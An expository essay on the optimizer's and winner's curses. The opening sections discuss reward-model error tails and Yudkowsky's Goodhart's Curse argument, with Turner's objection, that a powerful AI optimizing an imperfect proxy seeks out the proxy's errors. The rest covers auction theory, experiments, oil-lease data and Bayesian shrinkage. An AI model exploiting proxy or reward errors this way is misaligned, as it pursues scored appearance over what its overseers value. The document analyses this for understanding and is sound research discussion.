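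These results matter less for a choice among four drafts than for a search through millions, because four drafts rarely include a one-in-a-million error. To test whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used one reward model, a model trained on preference judgements to score AI outputs, to score 16,000 short texts written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests but does not establish that the errors are light-tailed. The researchers also thought the errors were probably not independent of true value.

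### The argument over Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's argument for Goodhart's Curse applies this reasoning to an AI system that is much more capable than people and optimizes a proxy for what they value. A more powerful system searches more options, so it will find larger errors in the proxy. A system that improves a plan in small steps, without listing every option, is also selecting from a very large space. Yudkowsky expects the search to favor areas where the proxy is especially noisy.

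He also doubts that the system could simply correct for this. A correction needs a prior distribution and an estimate of how noisy each score is. If either is badly wrong for some options, a wide enough search will tend to find them. He says a search can succeed if the chooser has a good prior and knows the noise, if the estimates are very precise, if the options share most of their errors, or if the best options are ahead by more than the uncertainty.

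Overstatement clearly grows with the space searched, and with equal normal noise, so does regret. But the editor's results kept improving up to a hundred drafts. A wider search makes the outcome worse only under further conditions, such as very noisy bad options or heavy-tailed errors. The Arbital article says that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse "in a convincing way", and gives Garrabrant's normal example as a case where selection works well. Thomas and Kwa offered their analysis as progress toward specifying those conditions.

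A reviewer of their post thought that independent errors were the wrong model for most of the cases people worry about. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually a good guide to its quality, but it might be no guide at all if the proposal contained extremely skilled manipulation. That is an extremal or adversarial problem, and we can't tell how serious it would be from the mathematics of random noise.

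Turner objected that Yudkowsky's argument has an implausible consequence. Turner's brother cares about him, presumably imperfectly. If any imperfection in a goal leads to disaster under powerful optimization, then his brother would create a worthless future for Turner after becoming superintelligent and taking charge. Turner concludes that either his brother's care is in some sense perfect, the prediction is right, or the argument is wrong, and he favors the last option.

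Turner writes an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected for care of relatives. Turner replies that this explains how the care arose but not how it escapes the curse. The imaginary Yudkowsky also suggests that people do not search hard enough to get the worst results. Turner accepts that rating an enormous number of plans and choosing the highest-rated one could turn out worse than doing nothing. But he says he would not decide this way because he already knows it is a bad method. He sees no reason to assume that every intelligent agent would use it.

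Much of Turner's evidence is introspective, which is an obvious weakness because someone with a mistaken idea of a brother's interests would use the same idea to check whether things were going well. Turner wrote the dialogue in August 2022 and published it with a warning that he now considers the presentation "somewhat confused". His objection still identifies a real gap, because whether an imperfect goal leads to a disastrous outcome depends on how the agent searches and what kinds of errors its goal contains.

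Turner and Yudkowsky agree about what happens when an agent picks the top-rated plan from a vast number with unreliable ratings, but they disagree about whether capable agents would decide that way. A milder search would help in cases like the raffle, where a bad option can win only through a rare error. It would do little for a chooser facing Yudkowsky's ten actions, who would have to find out which estimates were noisy.

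## Why an auction's winner tends to have overestimated

In many auctions, several bidders estimate the value of one object, and the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is probably too high, for much the same statistical reason as in the editor's case, where one judge scored several drafts. An auction differs in that the winner has to pay for the object and the other bidders are trying to allow for the same problem.

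### Private and common values

In a *private-value* auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and other people's opinions wouldn't change that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. The winner learns that everyone else valued the dinner less, but this doesn't change what it is worth to the winner.

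In a *common-value* auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but none of them knows how much. Economists usually treat sales of oil-drilling rights this way, because the oil under a tract is worth about the same to any company that pumps it. Each company has its own estimate of that value, which auction theorists call a *signal*.

Most real auctions have elements of both. Someone may want a painting for their own wall and also hope to resell it. Milgrom and Weber (1982) point out in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that the painting's authenticity may also be in doubt, in which case other bidders may know something useful.

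*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) distinguishes the risks in private-value and common-value auctions. In a *first-price* auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays what they bid. A lower bid leaves more profit but is less likely to win. Private-value bidders face only this trade-off, while common-value bidders also have to estimate the value of what they are buying.

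### What winning reveals

Suppose you think an antique is worth $5,000, but nobody else will pay more than $1,000. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a section of an economics textbook, uses this example to show why a bidder might lower their estimate after seeing how others bid. In a sealed-bid auction, you can't see the other bids before you place yours, but if you win, you learn that they were lower. If everyone follows the same rule and bids more when their signal (their private information about the item's value) is higher, the winner has the highest signal.

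Even if each signal is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest of five independent signals is too high 97% of the time, because it is too low only if all five are. "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", the 1971 oil-lease paper, says that a company might feel fine after winning a tract against two or three others but should feel "ill" after winning against 50, in a passage Thaler quotes.

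*Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse* (Holt and Sherman, 2000) uses a game with two bidders. Each bidder privately sees a random number between $0 and $10, and the prize is worth the average of the two numbers. Suppose you see $2. The other number averages $5, so the prize seems to be worth about $3.50. But if both bidders bid more when they see a higher number, you will win only when the other number is below $2. That number then averages $1, and the prize averages $1.50.

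In Holt and Sherman's model, two risk-neutral bidders who overlook that the winner tends to have overestimated each bid $3.00 when they see $2, and lose $1.50 on average when that bid wins. Bidders who allow for it bid half the number they see, here $1.00, and make 50 cents on average when that bid wins.

The reverse happens when the lowest bid wins, so a builder who wins a contract this way has probably underestimated the cost. A commenter under *The optimizer's curse* recalled reading about this case in a collection published in 1956, well before the oil-lease paper.

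### How much to subtract

Economists often study common-value auctions in the laboratory using a design that *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes in detail. The experimenter picks the object's true value at random from a wide range, with every value equally likely. Each of n bidders then receives a private signal, equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value. The bidders know ε but not the true value.

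The signals therefore lie in an interval of length 2ε. On average, n random points divide such an interval into n + 1 equal gaps, each of length 2ε/(n + 1). The highest signal is one gap below the top of the interval, and the top is ε above the true value. On average, the highest signal is therefore too high by:

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is 0.33ε for two bidders, 0.60ε for four and 0.75ε for seven. Because every true value was equally likely to begin with, the same correction applies to any winning signal that isn't close to either end of the range. Subtracting it from the winning signal gives the object's expected value.

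Suppose the true value is $200, ε is $30, and there are four bidders. The signals lie between $170 and $230, and from lowest to highest they average $182, $194, $206 and $218. From that signal alone, the bidder with $218 knows only that the true value is between $188 and $248, and the best estimate is $218. But if $218 is the highest of four signals, the expected value is 0.60 × $30 = $18 lower, or $200, so a bidder who pays $218 will lose $18 on average.

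When you bid, you can safely assume that your signal is the highest, even though you don't know that it is. If someone with a higher signal outbids you, the assumption was wrong but did no harm, because you pay nothing. If you win, it was correct. Auction theorists build this reasoning into the *equilibrium*, a set of bidding rules in which no bidder could gain by changing only their own rule.

### Leaving room for a profit

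A bid of $200 would only break even on average, so a bidder who wants a profit must bid less. A slightly lower bid wins less often, but the wins it gives up would have earned nothing, and the remaining wins earn a profit. In equilibrium, this strategic discount is 2ε/(n + 1), or $12 in the example. The bidder with the $218 signal therefore subtracts $18 for overestimation and $12 for profit, and bids $188.

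The two discounts add up to ε. To see why no bidder wants to change this, suppose all four bidders subtract $30 from their signals, and the bidder whose signal is $218 considers bidding $1 more.

- Before the bids are opened, this bidder has a one-in-four chance of winning at $188. The higher bid would waste $1 in those cases, an average cost of 25 cents.
- There is about a 1-in-60 chance that the extra dollar would turn a loss into a win. This happens when the strongest rival's signal is just above $218, and the object is then worth $203 on average. The bidder would gain about $15, which also averages 25 cents.

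The cost and the gain are equal, so the bidder has no reason to bid more. The same calculation applies to a small reduction.

A bidder who bids ε below their signal also can never lose money, because the true value cannot be lower than that. The exact equilibrium formula adds a small amount to this bid when the signal is close to the bottom of the possible range, but a negligible amount for most signals.

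### Why more bidders call for more caution

An extra rival affects a bid in two opposite ways, as Thaler explains. You have to bid more aggressively to win, but if you do win, you are more likely to have overestimated. In the laboratory model, these two effects almost exactly cancel:

| Bidders | Average highest signal | Discount for overestimation | Discount for profit | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
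| 2 | $210.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $180.00 |
| 4 | $218.00 | $18.00 | $12.00 | $188.00 |
| 7 | $222.50 | $22.50 | $7.50 | $192.50 |

The winning bid rises with the number of bidders only because the highest signal rises too. A bidder with a given signal should bid about the same against six rivals as against one, even though the competition seems much fiercer.

Kagel and Levin contrast this with naive bidders, who treat their signal as if it were a private value and reduce the bid only to leave a profit. In this example, naive bidders would subtract 2ε/n. With two bidders that is $30, which happens to be the correct reduction. With four it is $15, and the winner would lose $3 on average. With seven it is less than $9, and the winner would lose about $14 on average. Naive bidders bid closer to their signal as the number of bidders grows, but they don't allow for the winner's signal tending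 to be too high.

The discount for overestimation also grows in proportion to ε. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* likewise names the number of bidders and uncertainty about the object as the two factors that make an overestimate more likely. If the object's value were known to within $1, even with seven bidders, each would need to subtract only 75 cents for overestimation.

### Why a seller might reveal information

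Bidders' ignorance leads to overestimates, but Milgrom and Weber showed that if bidders allow for this properly, the seller usually does better by telling them more.

Suppose the seller of the $200 object announces the lowest of the four signals, $182. The midpoint between the lowest and highest signals is the best estimate of the true value, and each bidder still assumes their own signal is the highest.

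| Signal | Estimated value before | Estimated value after |
|---|---|---|
| $194 | $176 | $188 |
| $206 | $188 | $194 |
| $218 | $200 | $200 |

The bidder with a signal of $206 had subtracted $18 in case it was the highest. If it had been, the lowest signal would have averaged $170, so an announcement that the lowest is $182 is good news about the item's value. The bidder with a signal of $218 learns nothing new on average, but has to bid more because the others will. Kagel and Levin call this a "domino" effect and report that announcing the lowest signal cuts the winner's expected profit by about half, which in this example would raise the average price from $188 to about $194.

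Milgrom and Weber proved a much more general version. They assumed that bidders are risk-neutral and that their signals are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. Under these conditions, a seller who always reveals everything they know gets an expected price at least as high as if they hid it, blurred it or revealed only the good news. Revealing only good news would gain the seller nothing, because bidders who knew the seller was doing this would take silence as bad news.

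The seller can also let the auction reveal information. In an ascending auction with our four signals, the bidder with $182 should drop out at that price, and the others can then work out that bidder's signal. The bidder with $206 stays in until $194, and the bidder with $218 wins at that price. Milgrom and Weber suggest that this advantage may help explain why ascending auctions are so common.

If one bidder is better informed than the rest, however, publishing information can sometimes lower the expected price, as Milgrom and Weber found in *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (1982). This seems to happen when the seller's information is most useful in combination with what that bidder already knows. The argument also depends on bidders having made the correction. A naive bidder who thought the object was worth $218 would lower that estimate on hearing about the $182 signal,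 and the price could fall.

### Two meanings of the winner's curse

Economists use the term "winner's curse" for two things. One is the gap, $18 in the example, between the highest signal and the object's expected value to the bidder who holds that signal. The other is the money a bidder loses by ignoring that gap. Kagel would reserve the term for the loss.

In the first sense, the curse is present in the example even if everyone bids perfectly, and the winner still makes $12. In the second sense, the curse is a mistake that a rational bidder doesn't make. Thaler means the mistake when he writes that the winner's curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational. A reader who thought he meant the gap might conclude that sensible bidders can trust their estimates, but the theory implies that they shouldn't.

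A bidder can also correct for only part of the overestimation. Suppose the bidder with the $218 signal subtracts only $10 for overestimation and then $12 for profit, and bids $196. This bidder expects to make $12 but makes $4 on average. This is the milder kind of curse that Thaler described, in which the winner is disappointed but doesn't lose money.

### How the optimizer's curse differs

If four drafts are equally good, the editor's scores are like four bidders' signals, because both are unbiased estimates of a single number and someone acts on the highest. For normally distributed signals, the corrections in *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* are the same expected maxima (c_n) that gave the overstatement for equally good drafts, such as 1.03 standard deviations for four. Even with a million bidders, the correction is only 4.86 standard deviations. The textbook suggests that an oil company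 can work out the standard deviation from the errors in its past estimates.

When the drafts differ in quality, the auction correction is too large. In the four-draft example, the judge's noise is 10 points and the top score averages 64.6. Subtracting 1.03 × 10 would leave 54.3, but the chosen draft's true value averages 57.3. The correction overshoots because part of the chosen draft's lead over the others is real. In a common-value auction, all the bidders are estimating the value of the same object, so the top bidder's lead is entirely error.

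In an auction, the expected value of the object given the winner's signal also depends on the number of competitors, because each additional lower signal is further evidence about the same object. A bidder with a signal of $218 should value the object at $200 if that signal is the highest of four, but at $195.50 if it is the highest of seven. In the main example, by contrast, a draft that scores 64.6 has an expected true value of 57.3 whether it beat three drafts or ninety-nine.

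The closest equivalent for an editor is to ask four judges to score one draft and believe the highest score. The editor could fix this by averaging the scores. Bidders cannot average their signals because rivals keep theirs private, so they have to infer what they can from winning.

The editor and the bidder also risk different losses. In a pure common-value auction, the object is worth the same whoever wins it, so no bidder is a better or worse choice. The winner's risk is paying too much, because the price in a first-price auction depends directly on the winner's estimate. The editor risks choosing a worse draft than the best one available, but an inflated score costs the editor no money unless, for example, the writer's fee depends on it.

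Bidders apply a strategic discount to leave themselves a profit, even in private-value auctions, where they make no errors about value. The editor isn't bidding against anyone, so the editor has no reason to reduce a draft's score below its expected true value.

Rivals also affect the value of information. Milgrom and Weber note that if two bidders share the same accurate estimate, competition between them can eliminate their expected profits, while a third bidder with a less accurate but independent estimate may still make money. The editor, by contrast, benefits from a more accurate judge even if every other editor uses the same one.

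One company can face both curses. Milgrom and Weber mention a sale in September 1980 at which US oil companies spent $2.8 billion on 147 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico. A company in such a sale first picks the tracts that look most promising, as the editor does with drafts. It then tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, a pattern that *On Competitive Bidding* supports with a formal model. Its estimates could be right on average across all the tracts in the sale and still be too high for the ones it bid on, and even more so for the ones it won.

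## Whether bidders fall for the winner's curse

To follow the equilibrium rule, bidders have to imagine that they have won, work out what winning would imply about their estimate, and lower their bid to match. In laboratory auctions, most newcomers don't do this and lose money, and they improve only slowly with experience. It is harder to tell whether oil companies made the same mistake, because their losses can have many causes.

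### Jars of coins

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reported the first experiment in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*. In 12 classes at Boston University, 419 MBA students bid on the value of four items: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips at 4 cents each and 400 small ones at 2 cents each. Every item was worth $8.00, though the students didn't know that. They also wrote down their best estimate of each value, and the closest estimate won $2.

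The estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected the bidders. The winning bid nevertheless averaged $10.01, a loss of $2.01.

The students knew how many people were in their auction, from 4 to 26, but the number had no significant effect on their individual bids. Winning bids rose by about 18 cents for each additional bidder, as expected if people don't adjust, because a larger group is more likely to include a very high bid. Students who were less sure of an item's value bid less, but only by 3 cents for each extra dollar in the width of the range they considered 90% likely to contain that value.

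Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that "a handful of grossly inflated bids" affected the averages. Instead of assigning students to groups, they calculated the average winning bid across all the groups of a given size that a class could have formed, so one wild bidder counted in many groups. The students also didn't learn any results until all four auctions were over. A skeptic could reasonably argue that a few careless people had bid wildly and would have stopped after losing some money.

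### Auctions with feedback

Kagel and Levin designed their experiments to test that reply. Bidders usually started with about $10, and the experimenters added their profits and subtracted their losses. Anyone whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt and had to stop. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, the signal behind each one, the object's true value and the winner's profit or loss.

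| Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium prediction | Winning bids above the object's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

The last column compares each winning bid with what the object is worth, on average, to the holder of the highest signal. Inexperienced bidders lost money even after two or three practice rounds. About 40% of them went bankrupt, and the winner made a profit in only 17% of the auctions. Of all their bids, including losing ones, 59% were above that average, so a few wild bids can't explain the losses.

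The experienced bidders, who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment, made money in small groups. Some of this improvement may have come from the worst bidders dropping out. In *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (1989), Kagel, Levin and colleagues report that profits turned positive "with experience and bankruptcy on the part of the worst offenders".

### What the bidders had learned

When experienced bidders moved to groups of six or seven, their profits disappeared. They lost an average of 54 cents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but is far below the predicted profit of $4.82. Thaler gives slightly different figures for the large groups, a loss of 88 cents against a predicted profit of $4.68.

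Some decline in profit was unavoidable in the larger groups, since even equilibrium bidders earn less against more rivals. But predicted profit fell by $2.66 and actual profit fell by $4.86, so the bidders must also have bid more aggressively. Kagel and Levin confirmed this by analyzing individual bids. Three sets of bidders played in groups of both sizes. All three earned less in the larger groups, and for two of them profit fell much more than predicted.

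Kagel concludes that the bidders had learned what worked in a particular setting, not the principle behind it. Bidders who lose money in a group of four can learn by trial and error how far below their signal to bid, without considering what winning implies. But this doesn't teach them how to adjust when there are seven bidders, and the obvious guess, that they should bid higher against more competition, is wrong.

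In large groups, where the curse was strong, announcing the lowest signal reduced the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78, presumably because the most optimistic bidders lowered their estimates. In small groups, the announcement raised revenue, but by only 38% of the predicted amount.

Ascending auctions, which also reveal information, reduced newcomers' losses but didn't eliminate them. More experienced bidders did better. They behaved as if they were averaging their own signal with those of everyone who had dropped out, rather than following the equilibrium rule, in which each bidder averages their own signal with the lowest one. This simpler rule produced almost the same prices, and people can use it without understanding the winner's curse.

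Kagel and Levin also tried giving one bidder the object's exact value and telling the others they had done so. This didn't make the others more careful, though Kagel and Levin had thought it might because buyers are careful with used-car salesmen. In groups of four with the most precise signals, the less-informed bidders lost an average of $1.68 when they won, and in groups of seven they lost $3.68.

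With still more practice, bidders usually avoided losses but earned less than the equilibrium profit. In one set of seven-bidder auctions, people who had taken part in several experiments earned 76 cents per auction, about a fifth of the predicted $3.86.

### Gambling with the experimenter's money

Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that overbidding might be rational in these experiments. Bidders couldn't lose more than their balance, so someone with almost nothing left could bid high, keep any profit and leave the experimenter to absorb most of a loss.

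Kagel and Levin replied to this objection with simulations of auctions in which signals could be up to $30 from the true value. A bidder with a balance of at least $4.50 would not gain by being the only one to depart from the equilibrium bid, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had that much. The objection implies more aggressive bidding in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but the bidders were more aggressive in large ones.

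Lind and Plott then repeated the experiments but gave bidders a steady income from other auctions, so that almost nobody could go bankrupt. They largely confirmed the results. A later experiment by Cox, Dinkin and Smith gave bidders a fresh balance each round, large enough to cover any plausible loss. Across all their data, this did not significantly change bidding. Limited losses therefore don't explain the general pattern, though they might still have encouraged an occasional reckless bid.

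### Construction executives

Professionals can fall for the winner's curse too, despite the common objection that they would avoid the mistakes students make. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1988), in *A Comparison Of Naive And Experienced Bidders In Common Value Offer Auctions*, compared students with executives from the construction industry. The bidders competed to supply something of uncertain cost, and the lowest offer won. Both groups suffered from the winner's curse, and in both it got worse with more bidders.

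Construction firms bid for contracts all the time, and one that regularly underestimated its costs would go out of business. According to Thaler, the researchers' explanation is that the executives had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but depended on familiar cues. The laboratory auction had the same structure but lacked those cues.

A study by Harrison and List fits this account. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports that experienced people in that study largely avoided the curse when they bid in a familiar role but often fell for it in an unfamiliar one. The executives' poor results are therefore weak evidence that construction firms overbid in their normal business, but they suggest that an expert's skill may not carry over to a new setting.

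### The company that nobody should buy

Bazerman and Samuelson also devised a simpler problem that has no rival bidders. You can make one offer for a company whose current value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. Only the owners know the value, and they will accept any offer at least that high. The company will be worth 50% more under your management. How much should you offer?

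The best offer is $0, because the owners accept an offer only if the company is worth that much or less to them. If they accept $60, the company is worth $30 on average to them and $45 to you, so you lose $15 on average. In general, if they accept an offer of B, the company is worth B/2 on average to them and 3B/4 to you, so you lose a quarter of your offer on average. Most people instead reason that the company is worth $50 on average and therefore $75 to them, so an offer of about $60 should make a profit.

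More than 90% of participants made a positive offer, most commonly between $50 and $75. Paying them according to their results made little difference. In a later study that Thaler describes, 69 MBA students played 20 times and saw the outcome after each round. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

### Misjudging other people

In 2005 Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation called *cursed equilibrium*. A cursed bidder correctly predicts how often others will make each bid but underestimates how much those bids depend on what the others know. The degree of cursedness ranges from zero, for a fully rational bidder, to one.

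Lind and Plott noticed that bidders in common-value auctions often lose money, even though their bids are closer to equilibrium bids than to those of completely naive bidders. This could be because bidders are partly cursed, meaning that they make some allowance for what winning implies, but not enough.

Crawford and Iriberri offered an alternative based on *level-k* thinking. Level-0 bidders follow a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. Level-1 bidders choose the best bid against level-0 bidders, level-2 bidders do the same against level-1 bidders, and so on. A bidder may then overpay because they are wrong about how the others choose their bids.

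In both theories, bidders respond sensibly to incorrect beliefs about other people. Charness and Levin tested this with a game that involved no other people. They replaced the company with 100 face-down cards on a screen, worth 0 to 99 points. A participant made a bid and then picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. The best bid was zero, as it was with the company.

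They also ran an easier version, in which half the cards were worth 0 and the other half 99. The only sensible bids are then 0, which risks nothing, and 99, which is equally likely to gain 49.5 points or lose 99. Finally, they showed other participants the possible outcomes directly, as a choice among four lotteries.

| Task | Share making the best choice |
|---|---|
| Bid on cards worth 0 to 99 | 8–40% |
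| Bid on cards worth 0 or 99 | 30–59% |
| Choose among the equivalent lotteries | 85% |

The ranges cover different instructions and orders of play. More examples in the instructions helped, but repeated play helped little, even though each session lasted 60 rounds.

Boredom might explain some of the positive bids, since a bid of zero means sitting and watching. So Charness and Levin repeated the first task with cards worth 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and makes a small profit. More than 80% of bids were still too high. A taste for gambling isn't enough to explain the high bids either, because only 4 of the 46 people who saw the original lotteries chose the one equivalent to bidding 99.

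Cursed equilibrium fits some of the results if you pretend the computer is a seller. A fully cursed bidder thinks that a bid of B succeeds with probability B/100 and that the purchase will be worth about 75 on average, whatever the bid. The expected profit is then (B/100)(75 − B), which is highest at B = 37.5, and actual bids averaged between 29 and 39. But when only two values were possible, even a fully cursed bidder would have bid zero, and many participants didn't.

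Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about what a future event would reveal, whether or not anyone else is involved. Eyster and Rabin answer that their theory can also describe people who understand that higher offers succeed more often but don't think through why. If the theory is read that loosely, the two pairs mostly disagree about whether to call the problem a false belief about others or a failure to think conditionally.

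The card game isn't an auction, so people may make other errors when they bid against each other. In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro found overbidding beyond the standard winner's curse with just two bidders. Cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking explained some features of the bids.

### The wish to win

Kagel thinks a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman rules out another explanation of the winner's curse, that people overbid because they enjoy winning. People still fell for the curse in Holt and Sherman's later two-bidder game, where the equilibrium bids don't depend on attitudes to risk.

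Rivalry can nevertheless make overbidding worse. In *Pyrrhic victories*, people bid higher when the researchers emphasized the rivalry between Stanford and Berkeley than in a control condition. Both groups learned to bid closer to the optimum at similar rates. The experiment was small, and the difference in bids was significant only on a one-tailed test, so it suggests that wanting to win can add to the problem but doesn't show by how much.

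### Uncertain values and uncertain probabilities

A bidder could also start with a poor estimate of the object's value, before adjusting for winning. In *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) separated estimating from bidding by auctioning lottery tickets to groups of four students.

In one version, the students knew that a ticket had, say, a 60% chance of paying out, but the prize could be anything from 30 to 90 credits. In the other, they knew that the prize was 60 credits, but the chance of winning it could be anything from 30% to 90%. Each student received a private signal about the unknown number. A signal of 70 implies an expected payoff of 42 credits in both versions, and the equilibrium bids are the same too.

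When the prize was uncertain, the students typically bid about 14 credits more than the ticket's expected payoff given their signal, so they would have lost money on average even without a winner's curse. When the probability was uncertain, they bid about 4 credits less than the expected payoff, close to the equilibrium.

Three more experiments looked for the reason:

- Students who simply priced the tickets, with no auction, valued the two kinds almost equally, with a difference of about 4 credits instead of 17.
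- Students who had already taken part in auctions overestimated the average payoff of tickets with uncertain prizes, although they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Students who made the estimates before any auction were roughly right.
- When the researchers told students that they had the highest signal and what the ticket was worth on average, many lowered their bids for uncertain prizes, but overbidding didn't disappear.

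The remaining overbidding may have been partly a response to the competition. The students were bidding against the recorded bids of earlier participants, which they correctly expected to be high.

Competition therefore seems to distort people's estimates as well as their bids. Participants in the card game made a different error. They could see every possible value but failed to consider which cards a given bid would buy. Ngangoué and Schotter found this error too. After the auctions, students gave almost the same estimates whether or not they were told to assume that their signal was the highest.

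The better bids in the uncertain-probability auctions don't show that those students understood the winner's curse. They made the same mistake about having the highest signal, and the winners still lost about 10 credits on average, compared with 24 when the prize was uncertain. The researchers say that these students may have been no more sophisticated. It remains unclear why competition should inflate estimates of values but not of probabilities.

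### Did oil companies overpay?

Capen, Clapp and Campbell proposed the winner's curse based on evidence from real auctions. They wrote in 1971 that, since 1950, drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid "something less than the local credit union". They also showed that companies' bids differed widely. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

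As Thaler says, these gaps are consistent with a winner's curse but don't prove that anyone behaved irrationally. A winner could bid twice as much as the next company and still make money if both had bid cautiously. The companies' returns are more direct evidence.

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated those returns for 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Using a discount rate of 12.5%, they found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. The companies found nothing on 62% of the leases and made a profit on only 22%. The average loss is stronger evidence that they overpaid than the failure rate is, because a few large discoveries can pay for many dry wells. The leases lost money on average even though the price of oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which nobody could have expected at the time of the sales.

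Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied the same sales and got a result more favorable to the companies. They used a discount rate of 5% after inflation and changed several other assumptions, and found that the companies would have made money even if oil prices had only kept up with inflation. Whether the industry as a whole lost money therefore depends partly on the assumptions used to calculate its profits.

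They did find average losses on tracts with seven or more bidders, as in the laboratory. But their preferred explanation was that companies didn't know how many rivals they would face. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a company might reasonably have prepared for about four bidders.

If estimates are normally distributed around the true value, the highest of four is too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the highest of seven by 1.35. A company that corrected perfectly for four bidders, and left itself a profit margin of less than 0.32 standard deviations, would lose money on average when it won against six rivals. It could still make money overall, because it would earn more than expected on tracts with only two or three bidders. Laboratory bidders couldn't offset their losses this way, because the experimenters fixed the group size.

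Hendricks and colleagues also asked whether each of 18 major bidders, some of them consortia, would have earned more by multiplying all its bids by the same number, assuming its rivals' bids stayed the same. For 12 of the 18, the best multiplier was below one, with a median of 0.68. Texaco's was 0.15, so its bids were nearly seven times the most profitable level. Many of the bidders could have earned hundreds of millions of dollars more.

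These multipliers depend on what the companies later found, so a company that was merely unlucky would also appear to have overbid. If each company's multiplier had been equally likely to fall above or below 1, 12 or more would have fallen below 1 about 12% of the time. The size of the reductions is more persuasive than the number of companies below 1. Hendricks and colleagues concluded only that some firms "may have" overvalued tracts or failed to anticipate the winner's curse fully.

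The companies' behavior looked more rational when one of them had better information, for instance because it already owned a neighboring tract with oil. In such cases, the data strongly supported the equilibrium model. In a later paper, Hendricks and Porter again found signs that winning bids had been too high. According to Charness and Levin, Hendricks and Porter thought the bidders might have misjudged the number of rivals.

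### Complaints that could lower prices

Some economists suspected that the oil companies might be talking publicly about a winner's curse to persuade their rivals to bid less, as in a cartel but without an explicit agreement. Kagel calls this a simpler explanation of the companies' claims.

A wish to make rivals bid less would explain why a company might want to publish such an argument, but it wouldn't show whether the argument was true. A company that had honestly discovered its mistake would have the same motive, because if it lowered its own bids while its rivals kept overpaying, it would win few good tracts. The laboratory results also make the claim more plausible, because the participants had no cartel to organize.

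Baseball shows that real overpayment and collusion can occur together. A 1980 study concluded that teams were overpaying for free agents (players who could sign with any club). Thaler notes that the owners seem to have reached the same conclusion and colluded to stop overpaying. In the winter of 1986–87, no team bid for Jack Morris, perhaps the American League's best pitcher of the decade.

An oil company may not learn for years whether a tract was worth the price, and by then the people who chose the bid may have moved to other jobs. A company that wants to correct its bids may also meet resistance from its own staff. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department began to reduce bids further below the geologists' estimates, the company won very few tracts, and the geologists raised their estimates because they couldn't drill.

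## Shrinking scores toward a prior

Laboratory bidders had to guess how far to lower their estimates, but an editor who knows how good a model's drafts usually are and how noisy the judge is can calculate the right adjustment for each score. In 2006, Smith and Winkler recommended combining each score with a prior estimate of the option's value and ranking the options by the result instead of by the original score. In the abstract of *The optimizer's curse*, they describe such methods as "disciplined skepticism".

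### The formula

Before the judge reads a draft, the editor already knows something about it. This model's drafts have an average true value of 50 and a spread of 10, and these two numbers define the editor's *prior distribution*. Bayes' rule combines the prior with a score V. It multiplies the prior density of each possible true value μ by the probability density of the score V if μ were the true value. With a prior mean of m, a spread of s and a noise of e, all normally distributed, the result is proportional to:

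exp[−(μ − m)²/2s²] · exp[−(V − μ)²/2e²]

As a function of μ, this is another normal curve, so its average is at its peak. At the peak, (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/e², and solving for μ gives the *posterior mean*, the expected true value once the editor has seen the score:

posterior mean = m + r(V − m), where r = s²/(s² + e²)

The multiplier r is the reliability, the same fraction used earlier to split the winner's lead into real gain and error. Pulling a score toward the prior mean this way is called *shrinkage*, and noisier scores shrink more.

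In the four-draft example, r is 0.5, so scores of 72, 60, 50 and 40 become 61, 55, 50 and 45. The order is unchanged, so the editor keeps the same draft but now expects it to be worth 61.

Now suppose the judge knows one draft's subject well and another's badly. The prior is the same for both drafts.

| Score | Noise | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.8 | 66 |

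Shrinking the scores reverses the order of the two drafts. The draft that scored 70 has about an 84% chance of being the better one, and the other draft would have needed a score above 130 to rank above it.

Shrinking all the scores with the same reliability and toward the same prior mean corrects the forecast of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate wins. If the reliabilities or prior means differ, shrinkage can also correct the choice. For example, if a strong writer's drafts average 60, a weak writer's average 40, and the reliability is 0.5, then a score of 68 for the strong writer's draft implies a true value of 64. A score of 72 for the weak writer's draft implies a true value of 56, so the strong writer's draft is the better choice.

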